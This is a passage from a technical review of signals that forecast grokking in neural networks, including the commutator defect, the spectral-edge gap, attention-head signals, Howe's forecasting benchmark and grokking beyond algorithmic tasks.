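- ten times its baseline, the median of the first three values, and
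- an absolute floor of 20.

### How early the alarm came

Xu trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic, using half of each operation's table mod 97 and a weight decay of 1. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² grokked, but a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab did not. At a learning rate of 0.001, the onset of the curvature signal came 600 to 1,600 steps before T_grok (90% held-out accuracy) in all 12 runs that grokked.

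Xu then trained all six operations at six learning rates, with three seeds each. The lead fraction (lead time divided by T_grok) averaged 95% at the lowest rate (0.00003), 43% at 0.001 and 24% at 0.003. The same four operations grokked at every rate, which would make 72 successful runs, but Xu's analysis of lead times includes only the 43 with a detectable onset. The alarm may therefore have missed as many as 29 runs. Some misses are likely at high learning rates, where the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60 and could barely exceed the floor.

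The later experiments applied the same rule to SCAN and Dyck. Each task had one run that did not generalise.

| Task | Runs that generalised | Of these, with an onset | Lead fraction | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | up to 72 of 108 | 43 | 24–95% (averages per learning rate) | 1.27 |
| SCAN | 12 of 13 | 11 | 44–97% | 1.18 |
| Dyck | 15 of 16 | 15 (14 in Xu's text) | 17–98% | 1.13 |

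The lead times on SCAN and Dyck depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. The table uses the sustained 98% criterion from Xu's main experiments. In another analysis of the same seeds at one learning rate per task, Xu dated generalisation to the first step with 95% accuracy. This reduced the mean lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. At those learning rates, the network therefore spent most of the original lead going from 95% accuracy to a stable 98%.

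### Does the lead time follow a law?

The exponents in the table come from a power law that Xu fitted to each task:

lead time = C · T_grok^α

With α above 1, the warning covers a larger share of a slower run. The law fits with an R² of 0.97 for modular arithmetic, 0.99 for SCAN and 0.91 for Dyck. Xu suggests that once the defect spikes, generalisation is likely to follow within a window the law predicts.

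But the lead time is T_grok minus the onset step, so T_grok appears on both sides of the fitted equation. Suppose the onset came at step 1,000 in every run, and three runs generalised at steps 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The onset would contain no information about T_grok, but the leads would be 1,000, 9,000 and 99,000 steps, and a power law fitted to them would have an exponent of 1.17 and an R² of 0.99, almost the same as for SCAN. A good fit and an exponent above 1 therefore mainly mean that onsets are early and vary less than T_grok.

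The law is also hard to use as a forecast, because an experimenter who sees an onset doesn't know T_grok yet. For SCAN, Xu's fit is lead time = 0.149 · T_grok^1.18. An onset at step 2,000 satisfies this equation if T_grok is about 8,000 or about 24,000. For runs with T_grok above about 39,000 steps, the equation places the onset before the start of training.

A better test is whether seeds with an earlier onset generalise earlier at the same learning rate. On Dyck at a rate of 0.0001, the order was exactly reversed:

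| Onset | T_grok |
|---|---|
| 13,500 | 29,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 44,000 |

The onset predicted which seed would generalise first about as well as chance. Xu's results for SCAN and Dyck contain 22 pairs of runs that share a task and a learning rate and both have an onset. The run with the earlier onset generalised first in nine pairs and second in eight, and the onsets were tied in the other five. For example, all three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001 had their onset at step 200, but they generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

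### Alarms on runs that don't generalise

The onset may not reliably predict whether a run will generalise. In the modular arithmetic experiments, the defect also grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline on the two operations that did not grok, which meets the first half of the onset rule. The rule also requires the defect to pass a floor of 20, which would take a baseline above 0.67 for 30-fold growth, or above 0.43 for 47-fold growth, the largest reported. Xu doesn't report how many of these runs triggered an alarm, but calls the onset necessary but not sufficient for grokking, which suggests that at least some met the full rule.

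The rule would probably raise false alarms on runs without weight decay. Xu reports that the defect accelerated about as much in these runs as in the ones that grokked. Xu concludes that the defect can reveal changes in the loss landscape but can't predict whether the network will grok.

By the end of training, the defect had grown at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked and at most 47-fold on the two operations that did not. Early in training, however, the curves of the two groups overlapped. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms, but it would also shorten the lead time and probably miss more runs at high learning rates.

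Xu reports no false positives among six SCAN and Dyck runs without weight decay, meaning that none of the six generalised. Some of them could still have raised an alarm, so the false-alarm rate on these tasks is unknown.

### The effect of weight decay

The time between onset and generalisation also depends on weight decay, and not in a simple way. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers on addition and multiplication at the same time, with three seeds for each value of λ:

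| λ | Mean onset | Mean T_grok | Mean lead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6,600 | 13,133 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 15,400 | 16,200 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 19,133 | 28,200 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 17,667 | 45,067 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 29,467 | 97,933 | 70% |

Generalisation came on average 800 steps after an alarm at λ = 0.5 and about 68,000 steps after one at λ = 0.1. When Xu added a third task, a² + b², the dip at 0.5 almost disappeared, with lead fractions of 82% at λ = 1, 77% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.1. A forecaster would therefore have to remeasure the usual lead for each combination of tasks and weight decay.

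Xu reports that the onset came first in 42 of 42 conditions. But nine three-task runs were each counted once per task, making up 27 of the conditions, so there were only 24 separate runs. A single alarm also can't give the time at which the network generalises on every task. In one three-task run, the network generalised on multiplication at step 17,900 and on addition only at step 30,500.

At λ = 0.3 and below, the defect repeatedly jumped to 100–5,000 times its baseline and then fell back, while its rolling median stayed flat until just before generalisation. The first jump triggers the onset rule, which may explain the long lead times at weak weight decay. In the paper on SCAN and Dyck, Xu advises waiting for a sustained spike, but at weak weight decay this would probably eliminate most of the lead time.

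In the same experiments, runs without weight decay never generalised. Their final defects ranged from 0 to 52, so at least one run ended above the floor of 20.

### Speeding up and preventing generalisation

Xu also intervened in training to test whether curvature plays a causal role. To amplify its effect, Xu pushed the weights in the direction of the gap θ_AB − θ_BA or added random noise. To suppress it, Xu recorded the main directions in which the weights moved during an ordinary run and then, in a new run, removed the part of the gradient at right angles to them. The next table gives the effect on T_grok.

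| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 3,200 | 9,500 to 17,500 | about 2,900 |
| Push along the gap | no effect | did not generalise in time | about 1,500 |
| Random noise | no effect | about 8,500 | about 40% faster |
| Removal of part of the gradient | did not generalise | about 28,500 | about 4,500 |

Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking on all three tasks. The evidence from modular arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because removing all of this movement confined a network with 290,000 parameters to 16 directions, and confining it to 16 random directions also prevented generalisation.

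When Xu removed only 75% of that part of the gradient, generalisation took 20–25% longer with the recorded directions but was almost unaffected with random ones. This difference does not establish that the recorded directions are special, because we would expect the random control to have no effect in any case. The 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the control shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor, and AdamW largely cancels such a change by rescaling its steps.

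The speed-up on SCAN is also uncertain. Xu describes it as 32% compared with the fastest ordinary run, but a drop from 9,500 steps to 8,500 is only 11%. In the main SCAN experiments, the three seeds at the same learning rate generalised after 6,500 to 7,200 steps without intervention. The effect is clearer on Dyck, where a single push halved T_grok. But ordinary Dyck runs at that learning rate took between 2,900 and 7,500 steps depending on the seed, so the result needs several seeds to be convincing.

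In the two-task experiments, removing a much smaller part of the gradient appeared to prevent generalisation. Xu ran one seed at each setting for up to 50,000 steps. Removing 7% of the gradient outside the main directions raised T_grok from about 14,000 steps to about 42,500. With 10%, 15% or 25% removed, the network did not generalise, so those three runs are censored. With 50% removed, however, it generalised after about 37,000 steps.

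These interventions all change where the weights can go as well as changing the defect. In the modular arithmetic experiments, Xu repeated the pushes every 50 steps, at up to 500 times the size of a gradient step, and all 27 runs still generalised at about the usual time. The defect is therefore unlikely to trigger grokking by itself on these tasks, but it could still be a warning sign.

### The spectral-edge gap

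In April 2026, Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, examined the direction of successive updates instead of their order. The measure works as follows:

1. Take the last 20 updates of the attention weights.
2. Calculate the inner product of every pair of updates and arrange the results in a 20 × 20 matrix.
3. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix, which show how much the weights moved in each main direction.
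4. Subtract the third-largest eigenvalue from the second-largest. This is the gap, g₂₃.

If the largest eigenvalues are 50, 20 and 5, the gap is 15. If they later become 50, 6 and 5, it is 1.

The gap declined in all 12 modular arithmetic runs that grokked, by a factor of 40 on average, and in only one of 24 other runs. Xu calculates the decline by dividing an early value of the gap by one from after generalisation, so an experimenter who is still waiting for a network to generalise can't calculate it.

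The comparison is also easier than it seems, because 18 of the 24 other runs had no weight decay and all the runs that grokked had λ = 1. The experimenter could have told these apart before training. The exception was one of the six other runs with λ = 1, so the error rate is one in six instead of one in 24. Xu's February paper instead describes the exception as a run without weight decay that grokked late, at step 41,700. In that case the decline would not be an error, and the run would show that some of the supposed failures were only slow.

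The gap also depends on the size of the updates. Halving every update's length reduces all the eigenvalues and the gap to a quarter of their previous values. Updates about one-sixth as long could therefore produce a 40-fold decline without any change in their direction.

The timing of other spectral signals relative to grokking varies by task. In a run on modular addition, one singular value came to dominate the attention matrices at step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100. On SCAN and Dyck, Xu found that this happened only after generalisation. Xu also found that the share of the weights' movement in a single direction began to fall 2,300 steps before generalisation in a Dyck run, but was still rising on SCAN when the network generalised.

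### Cheaper signals from attention heads

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) proposes two signals that require no extra gradients. Both are computed from the attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer layer's attention mechanism. The first is the average cosine similarity between the heads' attention patterns, which is 1 if all heads have the same pattern. The second is the standard deviation of the heads' entropies, where a head has low entropy if it concentrates its attention on few symbols. Computing both every ten steps adds about 3% to the training time.

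In four-layer transformers trained on addition mod 97, the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking and fell to about 0.88 afterwards. Because the rise comes at about the same time as grokking, the similarity is more useful for detecting grokking as it happens than for forecasting the delay.

Verma also trained 210 networks with different weight decays (λ) and estimated that the boundary between networks that usually grok and those that usually don't is at λ = 0.0158. The boundary varies with the set-up. It was 0.0077 in a second experiment that combined four operations and stopped each run after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and 0.051 for a multilayer perceptron. Runs below the boundary that did not grok are also censored.

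Unlike Xu, Verma tested a forecast on new runs. Verma trained a classifier on 998 runs to predict at epoch 1,000 whether a network would generalise and stay accurate, rather than never generalising or collapsing later. The classifier used the attention signals, the weight norm, hyperparameters and held-out accuracy, and was tested on 50 runs with new seeds and two new values of λ, 0.025 and 0.04. Verma's fitted formula for T_grok predicts that runs at these values take roughly 5,800 and 2,800 epochs to generalise, so a forecast at epoch 1,000 should come well before generalisation.

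Before looking at the results, Verma decided to call the signals predictive only if the classifier ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one in at least 85% of pairs. It managed this in 80%, so Verma describes the signals as only correlational. Part of this result comes from other information, since the classifier relied most on weight decay, followed by the weight norm. The two main attention signals together accounted for just over a quarter of the total importance.

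## Scored forecasts: success rates, false alarms and transfer

Verma's classifier was tested on new runs and scored by the share of pairs it ranked correctly, which doesn't measure how early an alarm will come or how often it will be wrong. Howe's 2026 forecasting benchmark measures both. Its grokking half covers 466 training runs, some of transformers on modular arithmetic and some of networks that classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

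### The rules of the benchmark

Howe scored every forecaster under the same four rules:

1. A forecaster may raise only one alarm per run, so it can't try several times and count the best attempt.
2. Howe chooses the alarm threshold on a set of training runs and then applies it unchanged to other runs.
3. At most 5% of negative runs may trigger an alarm.
4. Howe writes down the predictions, and the results that would refute them, before collecting the data. The record is a public code repository with dated entries, not an independent registry.

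The third rule is informative only with enough negative runs. In one early attempt, Howe set the threshold using a single negative run, so any value just above that run's signal satisfied the cap. Howe therefore introduced the minimum of five negatives. This is still a weak guarantee, because a forecaster with a true false-alarm rate of 45% has a 5% chance of raising no alarm on five negatives. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 negatives without an alarm.

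Howe compared four kinds of forecaster:

- The norm clock uses only the weight norm and treats it as a measure of how close the network is to generalising.
- The content probe measures how much task structure has formed in the network's representations, much as the cosine gap does.
- The multivariate model combines several measurements into one score.
- The oscillation baseline uses the early oscillations of the training loss, the signal that Notsawo and colleagues proposed.

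### Lead times, with and without interventions

When the training recipe stayed the same, the median lead was 10,400 steps on seeds not used to set the threshold. This was about 60% of the delay, so the typical alarm came roughly 40% of the way through the plateau. On a fresh set of runs, the median lead was 18,000 steps. The longer lead doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was better, because leads tend to be longer when networks take longer to generalise.

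These warnings are much longer than those from most of the signals in earlier sections, and they come with a limit on false alarms. But they predict only that a network will generalise. To predict when, an experimenter would also need to know how much the lead time varies between runs.

Howe then tested the forecasters on runs in which an intervention controlled the weight norm. The norm clock's median lead fell to zero. Since Howe counts a late alarm as a lead of zero, the clock gave no advance notice in at least half of these runs. The content probe still had median leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, depending on the intervention. A rule that combined the probe with a norm window fixed beforehand had a median lead of 12,400 steps.

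### Why the norm clock stopped

A forecast based on changes in the weight norm cannot work when the norm is constant. The network can still generalise in that case, as Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that clamped the norm, reported in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*.

The copied-norm runs in Howe's experiment on representations show that the problem also occurs when the weight norm changes. An extra loss term that grouped examples by a + b raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. In the copied-norm runs, Howe used ordinary training with the same initial weights and data, and forced the norm to follow the same curve.

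A forecaster that uses only the norm would raise an alarm at the same epoch in an original run and its copy. Of the 30 runs with the extra term, 22 generalised, while none of the 15 copies did within 50,000 epochs. Every correct alarm on an original would therefore come with a false alarm on its copy. One of the copied curves came from a network that had generalised after 9,800 epochs, twice as fast as the same seed under ordinary training.

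Random groups provide a third set of runs with a high norm. The next table compares the three sets.

| Training | Weight norm | Confidence in the answers | Structure in the representations | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra term, grouped by a + b | 105–150 | 0.6–0.7 | forms during the plateau | 22 of 30 |
| Extra term, random groups | also far above normal | 0.6–0.7 | almost none until late | 0 of 20 |
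| Ordinary loss, copied norm | same as in the first row | above 0.99 | none | 0 of 15 |

Confidence separates the copies from the other two sets because their scores grew until the softmax saturated, but it does not separate the runs grouped by a + b from those with random groups. Only the structure of the representations separates those two, which helps explain why the content probe kept working when the norm clock stopped working.

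The norm is also a poor guide to timing among runs that all generalise. Howe tried several ways of limiting the norm while keeping the extra term. Two of them kept the median norm nearly the same, at 56 and 57, but one made grokking 6.6 times as fast as in ordinary training and the other only 2.8 times as fast.

In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) measured how much the effect of a given norm on grokking time depends on the training recipe. Howe held the norm at fixed values between 35 and 70, with three seeds at each value. Raising the norm by 10 above the best value of about 45 made grokking at least 31 times slower with the ordinary loss, but only 1.22 times slower with the extra term grouped by a + b. If both recipes took the same time to grok at a norm of 45, a norm clock calibrated on ordinary runs would overestimate the time needed at 55 with the extra term by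 a factor of at least 25.

In the ordinary runs, T_grok grew exponentially with the norm, as in the clamping experiments. If we take 45 as the critical norm, Howe's result corresponds to

T_grok ∝ exp(15.5 ρ)

where ρ is the norm multiple. This exponent is about twice the 7.5 that Truong and colleagues reported for a perceptron, and it is a lower bound, because all of Howe's ordinary runs at the highest norms reached the step limit. With the extra term, the exponent is only about 0.9. A forecaster therefore can't carry an exponent over from one network or way of training to another.

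### Look-alike negatives

None of the forecasters met the 5% cap on the modular-arithmetic runs once the test included look-alike negatives, which are runs that show the usual signs of coming generalisation but do not generalise. Howe found that these runs produced a stronger signal than the runs that did generalise.

No threshold can solve this problem. Suppose a signal reaches 0.4 to 0.6 before generalisation in successful runs, but 0.7 in several look-alikes. A threshold of 0.5 detects some of the successes but raises a false alarm on all of those look-alikes. Raising the threshold to 0.75 avoids the false alarms but misses every success.

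Two experiments show how such runs can arise. In the first, Howe changed the extra loss term so that it grouped examples by the tens digits of a and b. For instance, it pulled 41 + 52 and 48 + 59 together because both add a number in the forties to one in the fifties. A network can learn these groups, but it can't easily build them from the sine and cosine waves that solve modular addition. Only one of 15 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs, though some of the others had reached substantial held-out accuracy by then.

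The second case is one of the eight runs grouped by a + b that failed to generalise in time. Its held-out accuracy was 28% at the limit, and its eight strongest frequencies held 54% of the embedding's power. An alarm set at 45%, Howe's threshold for this measure, would have gone off.

It is debatable whether that alarm would be false, because accuracy was still rising slowly and Howe describes such runs as delayed. The benchmark separates unfinished runs from runs with a structure that blocks generalisation, but the boundary is not sharp, since one of the 15 runs grouped by tens digits succeeded. Some of the failures to meet the cap could therefore become correct alarms with a much larger training budget.

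Look-alikes also make low false-alarm rates from other experiments less reassuring. A network trained on random groups forms almost no task structure for most of its run, so a content probe can easily reject it. If all the negatives are this easy, a low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how the probe will perform on a network that has learned half of the right solution.

### A 34,200-step lead that did not hold up

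In the grokking half of the benchmark, a spectral probe that needed no labels gave the earliest warning, 34,200 steps ahead in the first analysis, but it failed a confirmation test. Howe concluded that the probe had detected the intervention rather than the approach of generalisation.

An invented example shows how this can produce an excellent score. Suppose ten runs have an extra loss term and generalise at step 35,000, while ten ordinary runs do not generalise in time. The extra term changes the spectrum of the representations almost immediately, and the probe raises an alarm at step 800 in all ten runs with the term. The probe has no misses, no false alarms and a lead of 34,200 steps, but it detects only whether the experimenter switched on the extra term.

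To expose the mistake, the experimenter needs runs that have the intervention but fail to generalise, such as the 20 runs with random groups. New seeds of the same two groups would not expose it. Wang and colleagues' alarm has a similar problem, since weight decay alone would probably have separated their successful runs from the others. In both cases, a long lead is a reason to check whether the signal reflects something already known at step 0.

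### Thresholds that do not travel

Howe also found that thresholds fitted on the modular-arithmetic runs did not transfer to MNIST, or vice versa. The scale of the signal depends on the network, the task and the optimiser, so the same value can correspond to an early stage of learning in one setting and a late stage in another.

Much smaller changes can also make forecasts inaccurate. When Howe added LayerNorm to the transformer for modular addition, the median T_grok dropped from about 20,000 epochs to 6,250. Any rule that predicts grokking a fixed number of steps after an alarm would need a different number for the modified model.

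The entropy formula can be far off when a threshold measured on one task is used for another. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports a threshold of 0.609 for modular addition and 0.655 for permutations of five objects. With the addition threshold, the formula would predict another 1,500 steps at the moment the permutation model generalised, although the whole run took only 4,380 steps on average. The thresholds for addition and multiplication are closer, at 0.605 and 0.589 in one comparison, and the error would be a few hundred steps.

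One way to address the problem of scale is to measure a signal relative to its own starting value, as Xu did in part. Xu's onset rule from modular arithmetic also went off, unchanged, in nearly all the successful runs on SCAN and Dyck, the broadest transfer of an unchanged alarm rule among the signals considered here. But Xu did not count how often the rule also goes off in runs that fail, so the result shows only that it still goes off on other tasks.

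Wang and colleagues also used a relative threshold, with less success. Their rule detected grokking on modular multiplication, with a shorter lead than on addition, but it failed in some other settings, including one with half the table in the training set. They also tried halving the learning rate whenever the alarm went off. This gave no reliable speed-up over halving the rate at fixed or random times, and one of the ten runs failed.

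### Why fewer false alarms can mean less robustness

Howe found a trade-off between suppressing false alarms and coping with a new training recipe. We can see how it arises from the weight norms in the experiments above. Suppose an experimenter wants to detect task structure and has these training runs:

- ordinary runs that generalise, with a norm of about 50
- look-alikes that do not generalise, with norms above 100

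A rule based only on structure raises alarms in both groups. On these runs, adding the condition that the norm must be below 60 removes the false alarms without missing any successes, so any search for a rule under a 5% cap will favour that condition.

When the experimenter adds the loss term grouped by a + b, networks generalise at norms between 105 and 150, so the rule misses them all. The structure-only rule would have identified them. The norm condition worked before because the norm happened to distinguish successes from failures in the training runs, and the new loss term removed that connection.

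Other changes would also make the forecast fail. Howe tried an extra term that only paired each question with its mirror image, such as 60 + 50 with 50 + 60. All 15 runs generalised, 2.7 times as fast as ordinary runs, but their median peak norm was 103.

Combining the content probe with a norm window fixed beforehand is a compromise. The norm condition can still reject some look-alikes, and the fitting procedure can't adjust the window to accidental features of the training runs. But the window is still an assumption about the recipe, so Howe recommends remeasuring each monitor's false-alarm rate whenever the recipe changes.

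A training recipe can also change after the alarm. Howe compared runs that kept the extra term throughout training with runs of the same ten seeds that dropped it after epoch 2,000. All ten runs that dropped the term generalised, but only eight of the ten that kept it did. Apart from rounding differences, the two runs of each seed are identical until epoch 2,000, so any signal measured by then gives the same forecast for both. For two seeds, that forecast must be wrong for one of the runs unless it accounts for the planned change.

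### The signals side by side

The next table lists the main signals that have a reported lead, forecast error or prediction of success. The first row is a baseline that uses no signal from the run. "Unfinished" means the runs had not generalised when the experimenter stopped them.

| Signal | What it predicts | Runs | Negatives | Error or lead | False alarms | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
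| Hyperparameters only (Kataria) | when | 297 that generalised | 59 unfinished | median error of a factor of 1.4–1.6 | not measured | to new hyperparameter values |
| Loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | whether, by step 10,000 | grids of η and λ | unfinished | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Weight norm, first-passage formula (Truong and colleagues) | when | 46 | none | 23% mean error | not measured | good for new η and λ, poor for some moduli |
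| Excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | that generalisation is coming | 1 main run | none | about 8,000 epochs | not measured | not measured |
| Synchronisation (Sivasankar) | that generalisation is coming | 180 | 1 unfinished | 405–1,960 steps on multiplication (means) | not measured | nine tasks, if the order of answers is known |
| ILDR (Golwala) | that generalisation is coming | 8 in the main test | none | 950 steps (mean) | not measured | leads from −500 to 14,800 steps |
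| Spectral entropy (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*) | when | 10 | none in the main test | 21% median error | rate not measured; one on a perceptron | needs recalibration for each task |
| Residual (Wang and colleagues) | that generalisation is coming | 17 | 12 unfinished | 1,068 steps (median) | 6 of 12 | partial across tasks; no alarms on a second group of seeds |
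| Commutator defect (Xu) | that generalisation is coming | 69 with an onset | alarms not counted | 17–98% of T_grok | not measured | same rule on three tasks |
| Attention signals with other data (Verma) | whether, at epoch 1,000 | 50 | failed and collapsed runs | 80% of pairs ranked correctly | scored by ranking instead | to new seeds and two new values of λ |
| Forecasts under an unchanged recipe (Howe) | that generalisation is coming | part of the 466 | blocked and built to fail | 10,400 and 18,000 steps (medians) | capped at 5% | to new seeds, but not between domains |
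| Norm clock with a controlled norm (Howe) | that generalisation is coming | part of the 466 | as above | 0 steps (median) | capped at 5% | failed under the new recipe |
| Content probe with a controlled norm (Howe) | that generalisation is coming | part of the 466 | as above | 4,400–16,400 steps (medians) | capped at 5% | worked under the new recipes |
| Content probe and fixed norm window (Howe) | that generalisation is coming | part of the 466 | as above | 12,400 steps (median) | capped at 5% | window fixed before the test |

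The cap in Howe's rows applies to the choice of threshold, so the forecasters could still exceed it, and on modular arithmetic with look-alikes all of them did.

Several other signals have no usable score. Synergy, inactive neurons and the spectral-edge gap lack a tested alarm rule, and the steepest fall in rank came after generalisation, too late to forecast it. Liu and colleagues compared their representation theory with when structure formed, not with T_grok.

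The figures in the table can't be ranked, partly because they measure different things. The 23% error is for a predicted grokking time, while the 1,068-step lead is how early an alarm came. Leads aren't directly comparable even as a share of T_grok. ILDR's mean lead was about 19% and the residual's median lead about 31%, but ILDR's test included no negative runs, and the residual raised false alarms in half of its negative runs. Much of ILDR's lead also came after held-out accuracy had begun to rise.

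The experiments also differ in their accuracy thresholds and in how early they test a forecast. The entropy formula, for example, had a mean error of 3.2% just before T_grok but a median error of 21% over the whole plateau.

Even within one paper, changing the scoring method can reverse which of two signals does better. The residual of Wang and colleagues ranked 93% of pairs correctly on their main test runs. When they scored another set of runs by each signal's highest value, the residual ranked far fewer pairs correctly than the weight norm did. In their alarm test, only the residual gave any advance warning, with a median lead of about 270 steps.

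A fair ranking would need to test every signal on the same runs, with the same definition of T_grok, the same cap on false alarms and the same look-alike negatives. Howe's benchmark does this for a few forecasters. Nobody has yet tested the commutator defect, ILDR, synchronisation or the entropy formula this way.

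## Evidence beyond small algorithmic datasets

Forecasting the delay requires a network that groks, and networks trained on ordinary data rarely grok without special preparation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, text and molecules by using only a small part of each dataset and multiplying the initial weights by a constant so that training started well above the critical norm.

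| Data | Network | Training examples | Initial weights | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | three-layer perceptron | 1,000 of 60,000 | 9 times the usual size | varied | test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set |
| IMDb film reviews, positive or negative | LSTM, a network that reads text word by word | about 1,000 | 6 times | 1 | training set fitted by about step 100, generalisation from about step 1,000 |
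| QM9 molecules, prediction of a physical property | graph network | 200 | 3 times | none | test loss dropped sharply near step 10,000 |

The delay disappeared on all three datasets when the initial weights were the usual size. More data also removed it. On the full set of reviews, training and test errors depended on the weight norm in much the same way, so there was no range of norms in which a network fitted the training set but generalised badly.

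Liu and colleagues think grokking is weaker outside small algorithmic datasets because tasks there depend less on the learned representation. A good representation raises accuracy from 95% to 100% on MNIST, but from chance to 100% in modular arithmetic.

The norm formulas partly carry over to MNIST. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay for values between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than this rule predicts.

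*Grokfast* (2024) reproduces the delay on the same three datasets and shortens it by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. On MNIST, the delay shrank by a factor of 22 and final accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. Neither network would count as having generalised under the 95% or 99% accuracy thresholds common in modular arithmetic, so T_grok needs a new definition for each dataset.

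The transition can also be gradual. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes grokking on IMDb in a one-layer transformer, again with settings chosen to produce it. Test accuracy rose more slowly than on modular addition and never reached 100%. As the training set grew, the number of steps needed to generalise first increased and then decreased. Kataria's power law, in which more data always helps, would be wrong for the range where the number of steps increased.

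It is unclear how often grokking occurs without such preparation. Xu and colleagues list further examples, including image classification and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but they cite Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), who argue that the effect may appear only in very specific situations.

Tian and colleagues offer a possible reason why large natural datasets rarely show grokking. Each new training example adds a constraint, so the region of weight settings that give a low training loss can only shrink. With few examples, this region contains many settings that fail on held-out data, and a network can spend a long time among them. With enough informative examples, almost every setting that fits the training data also fits the held-out data, and Tian and colleagues conclude that no choice of hyperparameters then produces grokking. But this depends on how much information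 the data contains relative to the network's capacity, and large models have more capacity as well as more information in their training data.

### Grokking with a rising norm

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) tested whether the weight norm has to fall for grokking to occur. The experiment used the MNIST recipe, with initial weights eight times the usual size, and left the weight decay at 0.01 but subtracted δ · Σw² from the loss, which rewards larger weights. With δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the norm kept rising and the network still generalised late.

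Such a tiny reward can outweigh weight decay because Adam rescales its steps. Once the gradients are far below Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the reward enlarges each weight by about 2ηδ/ε, or 0.004%, per step, while weight decay shrinks it by only ηλ, or 0.001%. On IMDb, Golechha kept the original settings, and the weight norm fell as usual.

Golechha proposes three other measures:

- Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's activations that lie below a small threshold.
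- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ |w| log |w| over the weights of a layer.
- Approximate local circuit complexity is the change in the network's output probabilities after the experimenter sets a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero.

Sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy rose, so it might give some advance notice. But a plateau is hard to recognise while it is forming, and Golechha gives no alarm threshold, lead time or false-alarm rate. Weight entropy fell only as the network generalised.

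Weight entropy may also just reflect the size of the weights. Golechha shows that N weights spread evenly between −a and a have an entropy of

N · (a/4 − (a/2) · log a)

which is highest when a is about 0.61. In the software that Liu and colleagues used, the weights of the network's 200 × 200 layer would normally start between −0.07 and 0.07. Enlarging them eightfold gives an a of about 0.57, close to the peak, and an entropy of about 12,100. Halving every weight would reduce the entropy to about 10,000, and doubling every weight would reduce it to about 8,500. It can therefore fall whether the norm falls or rises, even if the network learns nothing.

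Golechha also found that dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, removed the delay completely. The long lead times in Howe's benchmark came from MNIST networks that also had enlarged weights, so they aren't evidence that ordinary image classifiers have a delay to forecast.

### One-pass pretraining

A large language model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text, most of which it sees only once. The usual definition of grokking doesn't apply because the model never trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset until accuracy reaches 99%. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) adapted the definition for OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. They examined ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model) taken about 120,000 steps apart.

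They define the two dates as follows:

- A training text counts as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold ε and stays within δ = 0.05 of its value at the final checkpoint.
- A test question counts as solved from the checkpoint after which the model answers it correctly almost every time. Before each test, they briefly fine-tune the model to follow instructions.

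They then group the texts and questions by date and match each group of texts with the group of questions most similar in content. The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), gives the delays for four matched pairs from mathematics:

| Texts memorised at step | Questions solved from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
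| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking because each group has its own delay. They did not find global grokking, in which the model memorises most of its training data at about the same time and later improves on most test questions together.

Neither date is available during training. The memorisation date depends on the loss at the final checkpoint, so an experimenter at step 125,000 can't know that a text's loss has settled. A low loss also doesn't always mean that the model has memorised the text. Li and colleagues point out that the loss on a text can converge before the model has seen it, because the model has already learned enough from similar texts.

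The delays are also imprecise. The first delay could be anything from almost zero to 125,000 steps, because the questions may have become solvable at any time after step 5,000. Li and colleagues concentrate on groups memorised early, which favours long delays, since a group recorded as memorised at the first checkpoint can't have a negative delay. Matching the groups at random would show how much of the pattern comes from concentrating on early groups.

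### Expert routing as a signal

In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each text, Li and colleagues list the most heavily used experts in every layer, up to 70% of the total routing weight, and call this list a pathway. They calculate two measures from the training texts alone.

The first measure is the edit distance between the pathways of two texts, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one pathway into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 5 and 2 in successive layers and another uses 3, 4 and 2, the distance is 1. The second measure is pathway consistency, which compares the routing in neighbouring layers for a single text.

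The distance was low at the start of training because almost all texts took the same route. It rose as the model memorised individual texts, then fell after memorisation, while consistency kept improving. A low distance can therefore mean either that the model has hardly learned anything or that it is beginning to generalise. The distance between mathematics and code did not decline steadily, which suggests the fall reflects structure shared by related texts.

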